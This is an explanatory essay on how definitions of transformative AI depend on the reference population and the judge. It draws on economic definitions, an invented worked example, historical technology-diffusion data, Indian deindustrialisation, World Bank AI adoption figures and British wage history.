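# Whose vantage point should define when AI has become transformative

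## What does "transformative" mean, and what does a vantage point change?

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution, or to some other stated level of change. Researchers adopted the term because older ones, such as "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence", describe what a machine can do, and a machine could change the world a great deal without matching people at everything. They usually judge whether AI has become transformative by a milestone, which is a stated event or level. The usual candidates are explosive growth (economic growth about ten times the recent rate), mass labour displacement (the loss of jobs, hours or hiring because machines do work that people did) and loss of control (people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems that shape their lives).

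Transformative changes can reach some people before others. One country's economy can boom while its neighbour's stagnates, and a trade can disappear from a country where overall employment stays high. Anyone who applies a milestone therefore does so from a vantage point, which consists of a reference population (the people whose outcomes count) and a judge (the person or body that decides whether AI has reached the milestone). The choice of vantage point matters in practice once a law, contract or company policy requires a response to the milestone, because someone must then set the date on which the response is due.

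### The main definitions

The usual starting point for the term is Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post written for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that left a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition with three conditions, any one of which is enough. The first is that AI could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that later "becomes widely credited" as the main driver of such a transition. The second is that AI could do, at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide "and/or" more than half of world wages. The third is that surveillance, autonomous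 weapons or another AI-centred technology itself becomes the main driver.

The "and/or" in the test of jobs and wages means that Karnofsky accepts either of two counts. Both cover the whole world, but one weights people equally and the other weights them by pay. A system that could do the well-paid office work of rich countries might cover jobs that earn half of the world's wages, while most of the world's workers had jobs it could not do.

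Readers tended to underestimate how large a change "transformative" meant. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, tried to correct this by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those charts, the shift after the industrial revolution is far larger than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The charts convey the scale well, but they also smooth over events like the Black Death, which few people living in Europe in 1350 would have considered modest.

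*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set a lower bar, describing transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". Dafoe placed this between the mundane reorganisation of industries and revolutionary impacts on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, because people who focused only on revolutions might overlook their small beginnings. The first steam engines, for example, would not have looked revolutionary to most observers. A radical change in any one of the three is enough to meet the definition. Power, unlike wealth, has no obvious world total. If one state gains a decisive military advantage over another, the change is radical for both, and adding their positions together would hide it. Dafoe lists greater inequality "domestically and globally" among the possible effects, but the definition does not specify whose welfare, wealth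 or power must change.

The most detailed attempt to sort out levels of change drew on the history of technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, began from the idea of a general-purpose technology: one with many uses, wide adoption, long scope for improvement and large spillovers into other activities. Electricity is the stock example. Economists have long held that such technologies pay off only when other sectors innovate around them, a view that *The Agentic Economy* (2026) traces to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's work of 1995. Nuclear weapons fall outside the category, yet they transformed warfare, so Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted a scheme with room for both. They proposed three levels:

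- Narrowly transformative AI could bring practically irreversible change to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to war.
- Transformative AI, the middle level, could bring such change to most important aspects of life and society, as electricity did.
- Radically transformative AI could also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse trends that people had thought permanent, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

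All three levels involve irreversible change, breadth separates the second from the first, and extremity distinguishes the third. Breadth is measured across areas of life, so a technology that remade work, medicine, schooling and politics in a single rich country would score highly, while one that changed a single activity for every person alive would count as narrow. Extremity also leaves open whose lives must change. To illustrate it, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot global averages of economic output and war-making capacity over some four thousand years, but they describe the industrial revolution as a change in British society between the mid-18th and mid-19th centuries. The usual benchmark for AI therefore mixes one country's experience with global averages.

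Their test of irreversibility has the most serious consequences for particular groups. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. In a footnote, they exclude racial and gender bias in AI systems from the framework, reasoning that humanity has made much progress on such problems over the past century and that they are therefore reversible to a significant degree. This is defensible in a theory about the path of civilisation, but it settles the reference population without arguing for it. A century is longer than a working life, and a woman rejected by a biased hiring system throughout her thirties will not get that decade back, even if her granddaughter faces no such system. The test also depends on what the most capable group could undo, which may be far more than the injured group could.

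Economists have since preferred numerical definitions. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) tie the term to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital. According to the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), their threshold is an increase in productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical average. The increase might come from new goods and production methods, a sudden abundance of cognitive labour or new kinds of organisation. This threshold depends on the historical baseline, which differs between countries. If an economy's productivity has historically grown by 0.5% a year, three times the average is 1.5%, which might be an ordinary rate in another economy.

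In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an earlier draft of the agenda, the same economists, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, were more cautious about drawing any single line. They set out seven families of indicators, including inequality within and between countries, and held that no one point on any of them need mark a sharp boundary. They treated social welfare as the final object and the indicators as partial measures of it. Productivity is a rather indirect measure of welfare, since AI that raises productivity can leave a country that imports it worse off. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, which Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek wrote for a conference volume, describes a result by Athey and Morton in which countries that import AI suffer a "double harm": their workers lose jobs, and monopolistic suppliers abroad also reduce what their incomes can buy.

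The most demanding definition of the group is also one of the newest. For Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, transformative AI lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans and so, "if implemented", fully automates human labour. The definition refers to tasks and mentions no population, but their model makes the population explicit. Leaving out taxes and transfers, they write the income of a country's residents as

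*wH* + (1 − ζ<sub>K</sub>)*rK* + (1 − ζ<sub>AI</sub>)*p*·*AI*

where *wH* is what people earn from cognitive work, *rK* is income from physical capital, *p*·*AI* is income from AI services, and each ζ is the share of that asset in foreign hands. For the world as a whole both shares are zero, and all income stays inside the reference population. For a country behind the technological frontier they may be large. As automation moves income from the first term to the other two, output produced within the country's borders can rise while its residents' income falls. Growiec and colleagues add that, for those residents, it makes no difference whether the missing income goes to foreigners or to AI systems that no human controls.

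### Potential and realised effects

Definitions also differ in whether they date the milestone by what AI could do, as the phrase "if implemented" suggests, or by what it has done.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as systems capable of speeding up economic growth tenfold. She gave this definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a podcast interview about her 2020 forecasting report. She chose tenfold because growth had risen from roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution to roughly 1% after it. The world economy now grows at 2–3% a year, so a tenfold acceleration means 20–30%. Under her definition, the systems need only be capable of producing this growth if their developers sold them in a free market and people used them wherever it was profitable. If developers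 instead kept the systems for, say, military advantage, they would still count as transformative, even though the growth would never appear in the statistics.

This clause lets a forecaster predict what machines will be able to do without also predicting regulation, secrecy and how fast firms will reorganise. It also avoids much of the question of who is affected, since the milestone can pass before anybody's life has changed. But it doesn't avoid all of it, because whether a use is profitable depends on existing wages and prices. A system that costs two dollars an hour to run is profitable where people earn twenty dollars an hour for the same work, but not where they earn one. Present inequality between countries therefore affects which uses count as profitable. The growth in question is also growth in gross world product, the value of everything produced in the world in a year, to which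 a rich person's purchases contribute more than a poor person's.

The date can move earlier still. Cotra's report, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, mainly estimates the year in which a project could obtain enough computing power to train a transformative model. That year comes before the model exists and well before most people would feel its effects. The date can also move later when the definition is shortened. In Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson restates her definition as AI that "drives" gross world product to grow at about 20–30% a year. This keeps her growth rate but drops her condition about profitable use, so it describes growth that actually occurs.

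Karnofsky's two definitions cover both actual and potential effects. His first requires AI to bring about a transition, while the jobs-and-wages route in his second requires only that AI be capable of the work. He notes that neither definition strictly implies the other. The better kind of definition depends on the purpose. Potential gives earlier notice, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone stress it because nobody can be certain in advance how far a given system will change society. But potential is weak evidence that people have gained or lost. *The Agentic Economy* applies the stricter standard even to figures for AI investment, business use and data-centre electricity demand. It treats them as preconditions for economic change and does not infer productivity gains from them.

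### Four choices in every milestone

A milestone precise enough to apply requires four choices, whether it concerns potential or realised effects. The indicator is what is measured. The reference population is the people whose outcomes are included. The aggregation rule combines those outcomes into one figure, such as a total, a median or the outcome of the worst off. The threshold is the level at which that figure counts as transformative. Sorting the definitions by these choices shows which ones each definition specifies and which it leaves open.

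| Definition | Indicator | Reference population | Aggregation rule | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, jobs and wages | Tasks AI can do at about human cost | Workers worldwide | Number of jobs, or sum of wages | More than half |
| Dafoe | Welfare, wealth or power | Not stated | Not stated | "Radical" change |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, middle level | Lasting change in areas of life | "Society" | Not stated | Most important areas |
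| Cotra | Potential economic growth | Everyone | World total | Ten times the recent rate |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Productivity growth | An economy | Figure for the whole economy | At least 3 to 5 times the historical average |
| Growiec and colleagues | Tasks machines do better than people | Not stated | None needed | Every valuable task |

Whether AI counts as transformative can depend solely on which indicator is used. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, finds that fully automating production would sharply raise growth and lower labour's share of income, while wages could rise or fall because they depend on a shrinking share of a fast-growing total. Someone tracking output and someone tracking wages could therefore disagree about how much had changed, and both be right. Efficiency gains don't reliably measure well-being either. *A New Theory of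 Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites economist Daron Acemoglu's warning that cost savings from AI are not the same as welfare gains.

Indicators may also move in an unexpected order. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) outlines three paths. AI could change the economy step by step, it could first change how people find information and make decisions, or little could happen until AI research suddenly automates itself. Economic statistics would provide ample warning on the first path but very little on the third.

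The meaning of an indicator can also change over time. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors point out in their draft that people have probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks that humans performed in 1800, so a milestone of "80% of human tasks" has either been reached already or keeps moving further away as people take up new work. Karnofsky avoided the problem by fixing his list of tasks as of 2016.

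None of the four choices settles who the judge is. A statistics office in Washington can rule on the incomes of garment workers in Dhaka without giving those workers a say. A garment workers' union can rule on gross world product, but acting as judge does not give its members' losses more weight in that figure. The definitions offer little guidance on who should judge. Karnofsky expects readers to use their own judgment, although his phrase "widely credited" implies that general opinion will decide, probably long after the event. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that claims about levels of transformation are likely to be highly subjective, and they suggest pooling the views of experts. A published statistic narrows the judge's discretion, but the people who compile it still make choices. One chapter of the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce argues that present measures of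 GDP miss free digital goods and improvements in the quality of services.

### One set of events, several dates

An invented world of 100 people shows how far apart the dates can be. Ten people live in one country and own AI systems. The other ninety, thirty clerks and sixty farmers, live in a second country that rents the systems. Over twelve years the systems take over most of the clerks' work, and cheaper services slowly raise the farmers' incomes. The table gives each person's yearly income and the world total, in thousands of dollars at constant prices.

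| Year | Each owner | Each clerk | Each farmer | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 3,400 |
| 3 | 200 | 20 | 20 | 3,800 |
| 6 | 350 | 18 | 21 | 5,300 |
| 9 | 500 | 20 | 25 | 7,100 |
| 12 | 700 | 24 | 31 | 9,580 |

If the milestone is a change in income of at least half, up or down, since year 0, the clerks reach it in year 3, when their income has fallen from 40 to 20. The owners' country reaches it in the same year because its income has risen. World income reaches it in year 6, with a rise of 56%. The median person in the world, who is a farmer throughout, reaches it only in year 12. The second country's total income never reaches it. That total falls by a quarter, stays there for a time, and ends 7.5% above where it began because the farmers' gains more than offset the clerks' losses.

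The clerks are the worst-affected group, meaning the identifiable group that loses most from the change, but they did not start out poor. In year 0 they earned twice as much as the farmers. A rule that tracked the lowest income in the world would follow the farmers first, then switch to the clerks once they fell below the farmers, giving a path of 20, 20, 18, 20 and 24. That path never shows a change of half, even though thirty people out of a hundred had been through one.

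Other choices also change the date. If the threshold is a doubling of world income, the milestone moves from year 6 to year 9. If the threshold is instead a growth rate of 30% a year, the milestone is never reached, because world income never grows by more than about 12% a year. A definition based on potential would date the milestone to year 1, when the clerks still had their jobs, if the owners already had systems that could have raised world income by half with full and profitable use.

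The judge can affect both when a milestone is announced and whether it is announced at all. Suppose a statistics office applies the world-income rule and publishes its figures two years late. It announces the milestone in year 8, five years after the clerks have lost half their income. Now suppose the second country's statisticians choose to track the worst-affected group, but their records put all workers in a single category. Average income in that category falls by about a quarter, from about 27 to 20, so they report that no group has reached the threshold.

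## How unevenly did earlier technologies reach different countries, and is AI different?

Over the past two centuries, new technologies have reached poor countries with shorter and shorter delays, but poor countries have continued to use them much less than rich countries do. Some felt a technology's effects before their own firms adopted it, as India did when machine-made British cotton reached its markets. AI reached middle-income countries faster than steam, electricity or the internet did, but so far people there use it much less than people in rich countries do, and companies in a few economies own most of it.

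### When technologies arrived

The usual measure of how long a technology takes to reach a country is the adoption lag, roughly the number of years between the technology's invention and its first use there. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated this lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries, covering transport, telecommunications, computing, health care, steel and electricity. The average was 45 years. Lags varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years in Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, which put the average at 47.

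Historical records often don't give the year in which a technology reached a country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from how the technology's use grew. Use of a new technology climbs steeply at first and then more slowly. If two otherwise similar countries are adding telephones and growth is slowing faster in one, that country probably started later. The method needs data from the early years of use, and it gave precise and plausible estimates for about two-thirds of country-technology pairs.

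How long a technology took to reach a country depended more on the technology than on the country. In the draft, differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in this lag, and differences between countries explained 18%. Newer technologies spread faster throughout the two centuries, a trend that began long before computers or post-war globalisation. AI's quick arrival continues that trend, so speed alone does not make it different from earlier technologies.

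Countries could also catch up. Japan from the late nineteenth century, and the East Asian "Tigers" in the late twentieth, closed much of their lag behind other industrial countries in adopting technology during the decades when their economies grew fastest. Comin and Hobijn calculate that the timing of adoption accounts for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries. The rest has other causes, including how much a country uses a technology after it arrives.

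### How much countries used them

A country has adopted the telephone whether it has one exchange in its capital or a telephone in every house. To distinguish these cases, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates the adoption lag and the intensity of use for each technology in each country. Intensity depends on how many producers use the technology and how much each one uses. The data cover 25 technologies and 139 countries.

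Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper that extends this work, write the basic curve as

*y* = β<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>*t* + β<sub>3</sub> ln(*t* − τ − *D*)

where *y* is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year *t*, τ is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag. The term in brackets is therefore the number of years for which the country has had the technology. A longer lag moves the whole curve to the right, and a lower intensity, which enters through β<sub>1</sub>, moves it down. The full model also adjusts for the effect of a country's income on its demand for the technology, so low intensity is not simply another name for poverty.

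The table gives Comin and Mestieri's averages for eight of the technologies. Intensity is relative to a group they call "Western", which consists mostly of European and English-speaking countries, plus Japan.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity (% of Western level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
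| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Adoption lags were shorter for newer technologies almost everywhere, falling by about 1.1% for each later year of invention in non-Western countries and 0.8% in Western ones. But the gap in how intensively the two groups used technologies widened. On Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 at about 55% of the Western intensity, and one invented in 1983 at only about 24%.

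That trend is loose. The year of invention explains only about a tenth of the variation in intensity outside the West, and cars and telephones, not the newest technologies, are at the bottom of the table. Intensity may instead have dropped once, around 1860, and then stayed low, though Comin and Mestieri found that a steady decline fits somewhat better. If the decline is steady, poor countries should use AI even less, relative to rich ones, than they use the internet. If there was a single drop, the gap for AI might be no worse than the gaps for earlier technologies.

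The averages also weight every country equally, so a country of a billion people counts no more than one of five million. This weighting is a choice, though a natural one for explaining national incomes, which was the purpose here.

The effect on incomes was very large. In 1820, average income per head in the West was 1.9 times the average elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimated lags and intensities into a model of growth, the gap widened by a factor of 2.95 between those years, about 75% of the 3.9-fold widening in the historical data. Late arrival accounted for half of the model's nineteenth-century divergence, and lower intensity for the other half. In the twentieth century, faster arrival narrowed the income gap, but lower intensity widened it by more. If intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the ratio of incomes in 2000 would have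 been almost the same as in 1820.

"Accounts for" does not mean "caused" here. Comin and Mestieri do not explain why intensity diverged, and they note that the obvious explanations fit badly, since geography has not changed and the quality of institutions has converged. Richer countries may use more of a technology partly because other things made them rich. The model adjusts for this, and when they let demand for technology rise more than in proportion to income, the share of the income divergence it accounts for fell only to 67%. An earlier working paper, *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, attributed about 40% of the differences in income between countries to intensity, but it examined the size of those differences, not their growth over time.

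The simulation also gives the industrial revolution several dates. The world's best available technology starts to improve faster in 1765, the year of James Watt's steam engine. Western growth stays at its pre-industrial rate until about 1830 and reaches 2% a year by 1900. Elsewhere, growth takes off around 1870 and is still only 1.5% in 2000. An observer who used 2% growth as the milestone could therefore have declared the West transformed in 1900, but not the other countries even a century later. The model puts the whole acceleration in technology in one year, but recorded growth was also uneven, at 1.95% a year in the West and 1.02% elsewhere from 1913 to 2000.

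Recent technologies give some reason to expect smaller gaps. Fink and colleagues extended the list to 31 technologies and found that developing economies use them, on average, at 53% of the intensity of advanced ones. The gap widened by about 0.3% with each later year of invention for technologies invented before 1990, but narrowed by about 1.2% per year for those invented after. Fink and colleagues interpret the narrowing as leapfrogging, with countries skipping fixed telephone lines and going straight to mobile networks.

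However, the later group consists of just three technologies, the second, third and fourth generations of mobile network, and the data for them measure how many people live within a network's coverage. A farmer who lives within 4G coverage but owns no phone is therefore counted. On this measure, developing economies score 135% of the advanced level for 4G. For mobile phones and the internet, which are older technologies in the data, they score 43% and 44%. Poor countries have caught up in access to mobile networks, but the evidence that they have caught up in use is much weaker.

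### Transformed by imports

An adoption lag is measured to when a technology is first used inside a country. Mechanical spindles took an average of 130 years to reach the countries for which Comin and Mestieri have usable estimates, arriving around 1909 on average. But cheap imports of machine-made cloth can change a country that hasn't adopted the machines. Nineteenth-century India is the most debated example.

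The trade had originally run the other way. Broadberry and Gupta's *Cotton Textiles and the Great Divergence* describes how Indian cottons became fashionable in Britain and gave British producers a market worth capturing. British wages were too high for producers to copy India's labour-intensive methods, so they looked for ways to save labour. The price of cloth is determined by the unit labour cost, which is the wage divided by output per worker. If a British worker earned five times as much as an Indian one and produced ten times as much cloth, British labour would cost half as much per yard. British output per worker eventually grew enough to bring unit labour costs below India's, despite the much higher wages.

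Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, in *India and the great divergence*, estimate that Indian GDP per head fell from over 60% of the British level in 1600 to less than 15% in 1871. They also find that India's industrial output fell slightly in the first three decades of the nineteenth century. They call this "strong" deindustrialisation, as opposed to the weaker and more common kind, in which industry shrinks only as a share of the economy.

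British machinery explains at most part of that relative decline. By the same estimates, Indian GDP per head fell steadily through the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, mostly before spinning machines existed, and stabilised in the nineteenth, when machine-made cloth arrived. Much of the later widening of the gap came from growth in Britain. British competition fits the fall in India's industrial output much better, but India was by then coming under British rule, and colonial free-trade policy opened its market to British machine-made goods. Because the machines and the policy arrived close together, their effects are hard to separate.

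Historians also disagree about what happened to the people who made cloth by hand, and even the number of spinners and weavers is uncertain. *Indian deindustrialization revisited* (Nagar, 2026) makes new estimates of employment between 1800 and 1940 from the total quantity of materials used and plausible values for output per worker. An error in the assumed output could double or halve the estimated loss of work. For example, if hand-spinners worked 100,000 tonnes of cotton a year, there were two million of them at 50 kilograms each and four million at 25 kilograms each.

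Machine-spun yarn competed with hand-spinners but gave weavers a cheaper raw material, and some historians argue that this saving offset the fall in the price of cloth. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy argues that British industrialisation and free trade widened inequality among hand-weavers but did not ruin them all. In his account, hand-weaving involved different skills, and weavers whose designs added to the quality of the cloth fared differently from the rest.

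The dispute is partly about size and partly about whom to count. National income, industrial output, the number of hand-spinners and the earnings of skilled weavers did not all move together. Still, the case establishes that the date a country adopts a technology can be a poor guide to when that technology starts to change people's lives there.

### How fast AI has arrived, and how much people use it

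AI seems to be reaching poorer countries much faster than earlier technologies did. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, an assessment of AI in developing countries, high-income countries began using the steam engine about 80 years before lower-income countries adopted it widely. The gap was 40 years for electricity and 20 years for computers and the internet. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States. Within six months, middle-income countries accounted for half of the traffic.

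These figures are not quite comparable, because the older gaps end when lower-income countries had adopted a technology widely, whereas the ChatGPT figure is based on where visits came from. Measuring to wide adoption is also why the Bank's 20 years for the internet is so much longer than Comin and Mestieri's average lag of six years, which runs from invention to first use. Low- and middle-income countries have 6.8 billion people, more than four-fifths of the world's population, so half of the traffic was still less than their share.

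The Bank also gives figures that come closer to measuring wide adoption. By April 2025, almost two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted it, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. An internet user in a rich country was about 35 times as likely to use it as one in a poor country. The gap between whole populations must be even wider, because these percentages leave out everyone who is offline.

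These figures are more than a year old, and AI use has grown quickly since. They also cover only ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China. Because China is an upper-middle-income country with its own chatbots, the figures may understate AI use in countries at that income level. But the gap between high- and low-income countries is so wide that newer figures covering more products would probably still show one. AI could take another decade to become common in the poorest countries and still spread there faster than the internet, which took 20 years.

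Newer evidence on firms shows a smaller but still substantial gap. In October 2026, the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reported that about 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States. The Indian rate is a little over half the American one, close to the average intensity that Comin and Mestieri found for earlier technologies, although the measures differ. The share of firms using AI does not measure how much each firm uses it, and the gap between the two countries is wider for advanced applications. The Indian figure also covers only formal businesses, so it leaves out the country's many informal workers.

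The World Bank's *World Development Report* states in one chart heading that AI adoption among firms in developing countries has surged to match that of the United States, and in another that developing countries still lag. Different samples and definitions of AI use may explain the discrepancy. According to the second heading, the kinds of jobs people do in developing countries explain only part of the lag.

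Much of the rest is probably due to what the Bank calls complements, the things people need to use AI well. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools have no reliable electricity, more than two-thirds have no dependable internet, and almost nine out of ten 10-year-olds cannot read a simple text. About 900 million people in the region are offline. Earlier technologies also needed complements, such as roads for cars, and Comin and Mestieri list a shortage of them as one possible reason for low intensity. AI can get around some of these shortages, since a person who cannot read can still ask for advice by voice on a basic phone, but it still needs power and a network at some point in the chain.

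AI also has to suit the place where people use it. The Bank describes a medical tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on data from high-income countries. In adoption figures, a clinic using such a tool would look the same as one whose software suited its patients, although the benefits would be very different.

### What AI could do to jobs and incomes

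The share of jobs that AI could affect also varies with national income. The World Bank (2026) estimates that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. The shares of jobs in which AI could meaningfully raise productivity are much closer, at 18.7% and 16.2%. For each job at risk, AI could therefore make about 1.3 jobs more productive in high-income countries and about 3.6 in low- and middle-income countries. The difference arises mainly because AI is better suited to cognitive work than to manual work, which more people do in poorer countries.

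Automation could affect more people outside high-income countries than in them, even though it affects a smaller share of jobs there. About 1.4 billion people live in high-income countries and 6.8 billion in the rest. If the same proportion of people had jobs in both groups, 4.5% of jobs in the rest would be about 1.5 times as many as 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries. This is a rough calculation, since employment rates do differ.

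Both estimates are of potential effects, so the jobs at risk may never be harmed. Benefiting from the potential gains depends on electricity, connections and skills that many workers lack. An estimate of 16.2% for a group of countries can therefore include many workers who could not benefit today.

Estimates of this kind describe the tasks in people's jobs, not who will decide to automate them. As with Indian cotton, that decision may be made abroad. The Bank warns that countries that rely on business process outsourcing, such as call centres and back-office work for foreign clients, face growing pressure as AI automates more of it. A firm in London could replace a call centre in Manila with an AI system even if no firm in the Philippines used AI. The call-centre workers would lose their jobs without any change in the Philippines' AI adoption figures.

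Some differences from the cotton case are encouraging. A call-centre company can start using the same AI systems as its clients within weeks and sell services that combine them with its staff. The World Bank reports that South Asian sectors exposed to AI are attracting more international partnerships and becoming more integrated into global supply chains. Foreign demand puts these jobs at risk, but so far it also appears to be bringing in business.

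The Bank concludes from this that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, because it supplies expertise that is scarce there. In the Indian state of Telangana, for example, farmers who received AI weather forecasts adjusted what they planted and spent, and some saved as much as $560. The Bank also notes that the countries that gained most from earlier general-purpose technologies were not always the ones that invented them, which the records of Japan and the Tigers support.

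The Bank's own evidence also supports a gloomier forecast. If exposure and adoption stay at their current levels, it expects AI to raise productivity much less in emerging and developing economies than in advanced ones. It acknowledges that definitive evidence of AI speeding up growth, creating jobs or improving services at scale is hard to find. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The Bank says success depends on governments acting quickly on power, connectivity, skills and institutions. More than 80 countries had published national AI strategies by mid-2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so.

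Both forecasts could be right. Developing countries could gain a great deal from AI and still fall further behind, much as in the twentieth century, when their incomes rose but those of rich countries rose faster. The Bank is mainly optimistic about how much better people in developing countries could live than they do now, while forecasts of divergence compare them with people elsewhere. History gives more support to divergence as the default, since new technologies have reached developing countries increasingly quickly over two centuries without closing the gap in use. That does not make divergence inevitable, and the spread of mobile networks shows that access, at least, can become nearly equal within a few years.

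### Who owns the technology

Comin and Mestieri's method does not account for ownership. A spindle in Bombay counts as Indian use whether the profits go to a family in Bombay or to shareholders in Manchester. This omission matters more for AI, because a firm can use an AI system heavily even if no part of the system is in the firm's country.

Most of the leading listed AI companies are based in the United States or China. The largest data-centre operators plan to spend more on data centres in 2026 than the annual output of many countries. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and only 5% of the region's data centres are equipped for AI. The Bank sees a danger in this concentration but also an advantage, because developing countries can adapt models that others have spent billions of dollars building.

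The size of that advantage depends on the terms of use. Many companies, including several Chinese ones, release models that anyone can download and modify, and a business that runs such a model on its own machines pays its developer nothing. But the share of notable new models released this way has been falling since 2020, and running them still takes computing power. A business that rents a model over the internet depends on a foreign supplier, which can raise the price or cut off access. Steam engine makers had no such control over the engines they had sold, though mill owners still had to find coal and spare parts.

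Ownership also determines where the income goes, as in Growiec and colleagues' equation. A country whose office workers all used AI every day would score highly on both access and intensity. But if foreigners owned the systems, its residents would gain only what they saved or earned by using AI, minus what they paid for it.

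## Who lost from earlier technologies while the average rose?

Britain industrialised first and its firms owned the new machines, yet for about half a century the average British worker gained little from them, and some lost most of their income. In the United States, the cotton gin, the automatic telephone exchange and the electric power line also had very different effects on different people. Most of those who did worst could not move to the places or jobs where the gains appeared. Many of the gains went to people who started work later.

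### British wages from 1780 to 1840

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) names this period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. It compares estimates of GDP with Charles Feinstein's index of manual workers' real wages. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The worst stretch was from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and real wages did not grow.

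By Allen's estimates, the difference went to the owners of capital. Their share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the middle of the nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60% to about half. To explain this, Allen used a model in which output is

*Y* = *f*(*AL*, *K*, *T*)

where *L* is the number of workers, *K* is capital, *T* is land and *A* is technology that makes each worker more productive. A rise in *A* has the same effect as adding workers, so capital becomes scarce relative to labour. Because the two were poor substitutes for each other, the owners of capital received a larger share of income. They saved part of it and invested in more machines and buildings. Once *K* was growing as fast as *AL*, wages rose in line with output. In this model the pause financed the investment that eventually ended it.

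Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, put more weight on power and on the kind of technology. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. New kinds of work were also scarce until the railways spread. Both explanations fit the timing, but they differ on whether wages would have caught up without political change, and the national figures cannot settle that.

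Economic historians also disagree about how much wages rose. Most series start from daily wages and assume a number of days worked. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) avoids this assumption by using payments to workers hired by the year. Gregory Clark used a different consumer price index. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) sets out the results and revises Allen's figure for output.

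| Measure | Source of the estimate | Rise, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Real wages | Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages | Feinstein's wages, Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wages | Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages | Clark | 46.5% |
| Output per worker | Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker | Crafts | 38% |

Workers received a small part of the growth in output according to the lowest wage series, and more than all of it according to the highest. Allen replies that some of Clark's price data are worse than Feinstein's, and that even Clark's index shows a pause, though a milder one. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the two higher series. Part of a rise in yearly income may come from working more days. Humphries and Weisdorf themselves attribute early growth to an "Industrious Revolution", so their 35% could overstate the gain per day worked.

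Crafts's main objection concerns prices. Labour's share of national income is

*LS* = (*w*/*p*) / (*Y*/*L*)

where *w* is the money wage and *p* is the price of everything the economy produces. Allen had to use the price of what workers bought, because no good series for *p* existed at the time. The two prices diverged as cotton cloth and other British exports became cheaper. When Crafts used the newer series for *p*, labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, and the growth in profits came at the expense of landowners' rents.

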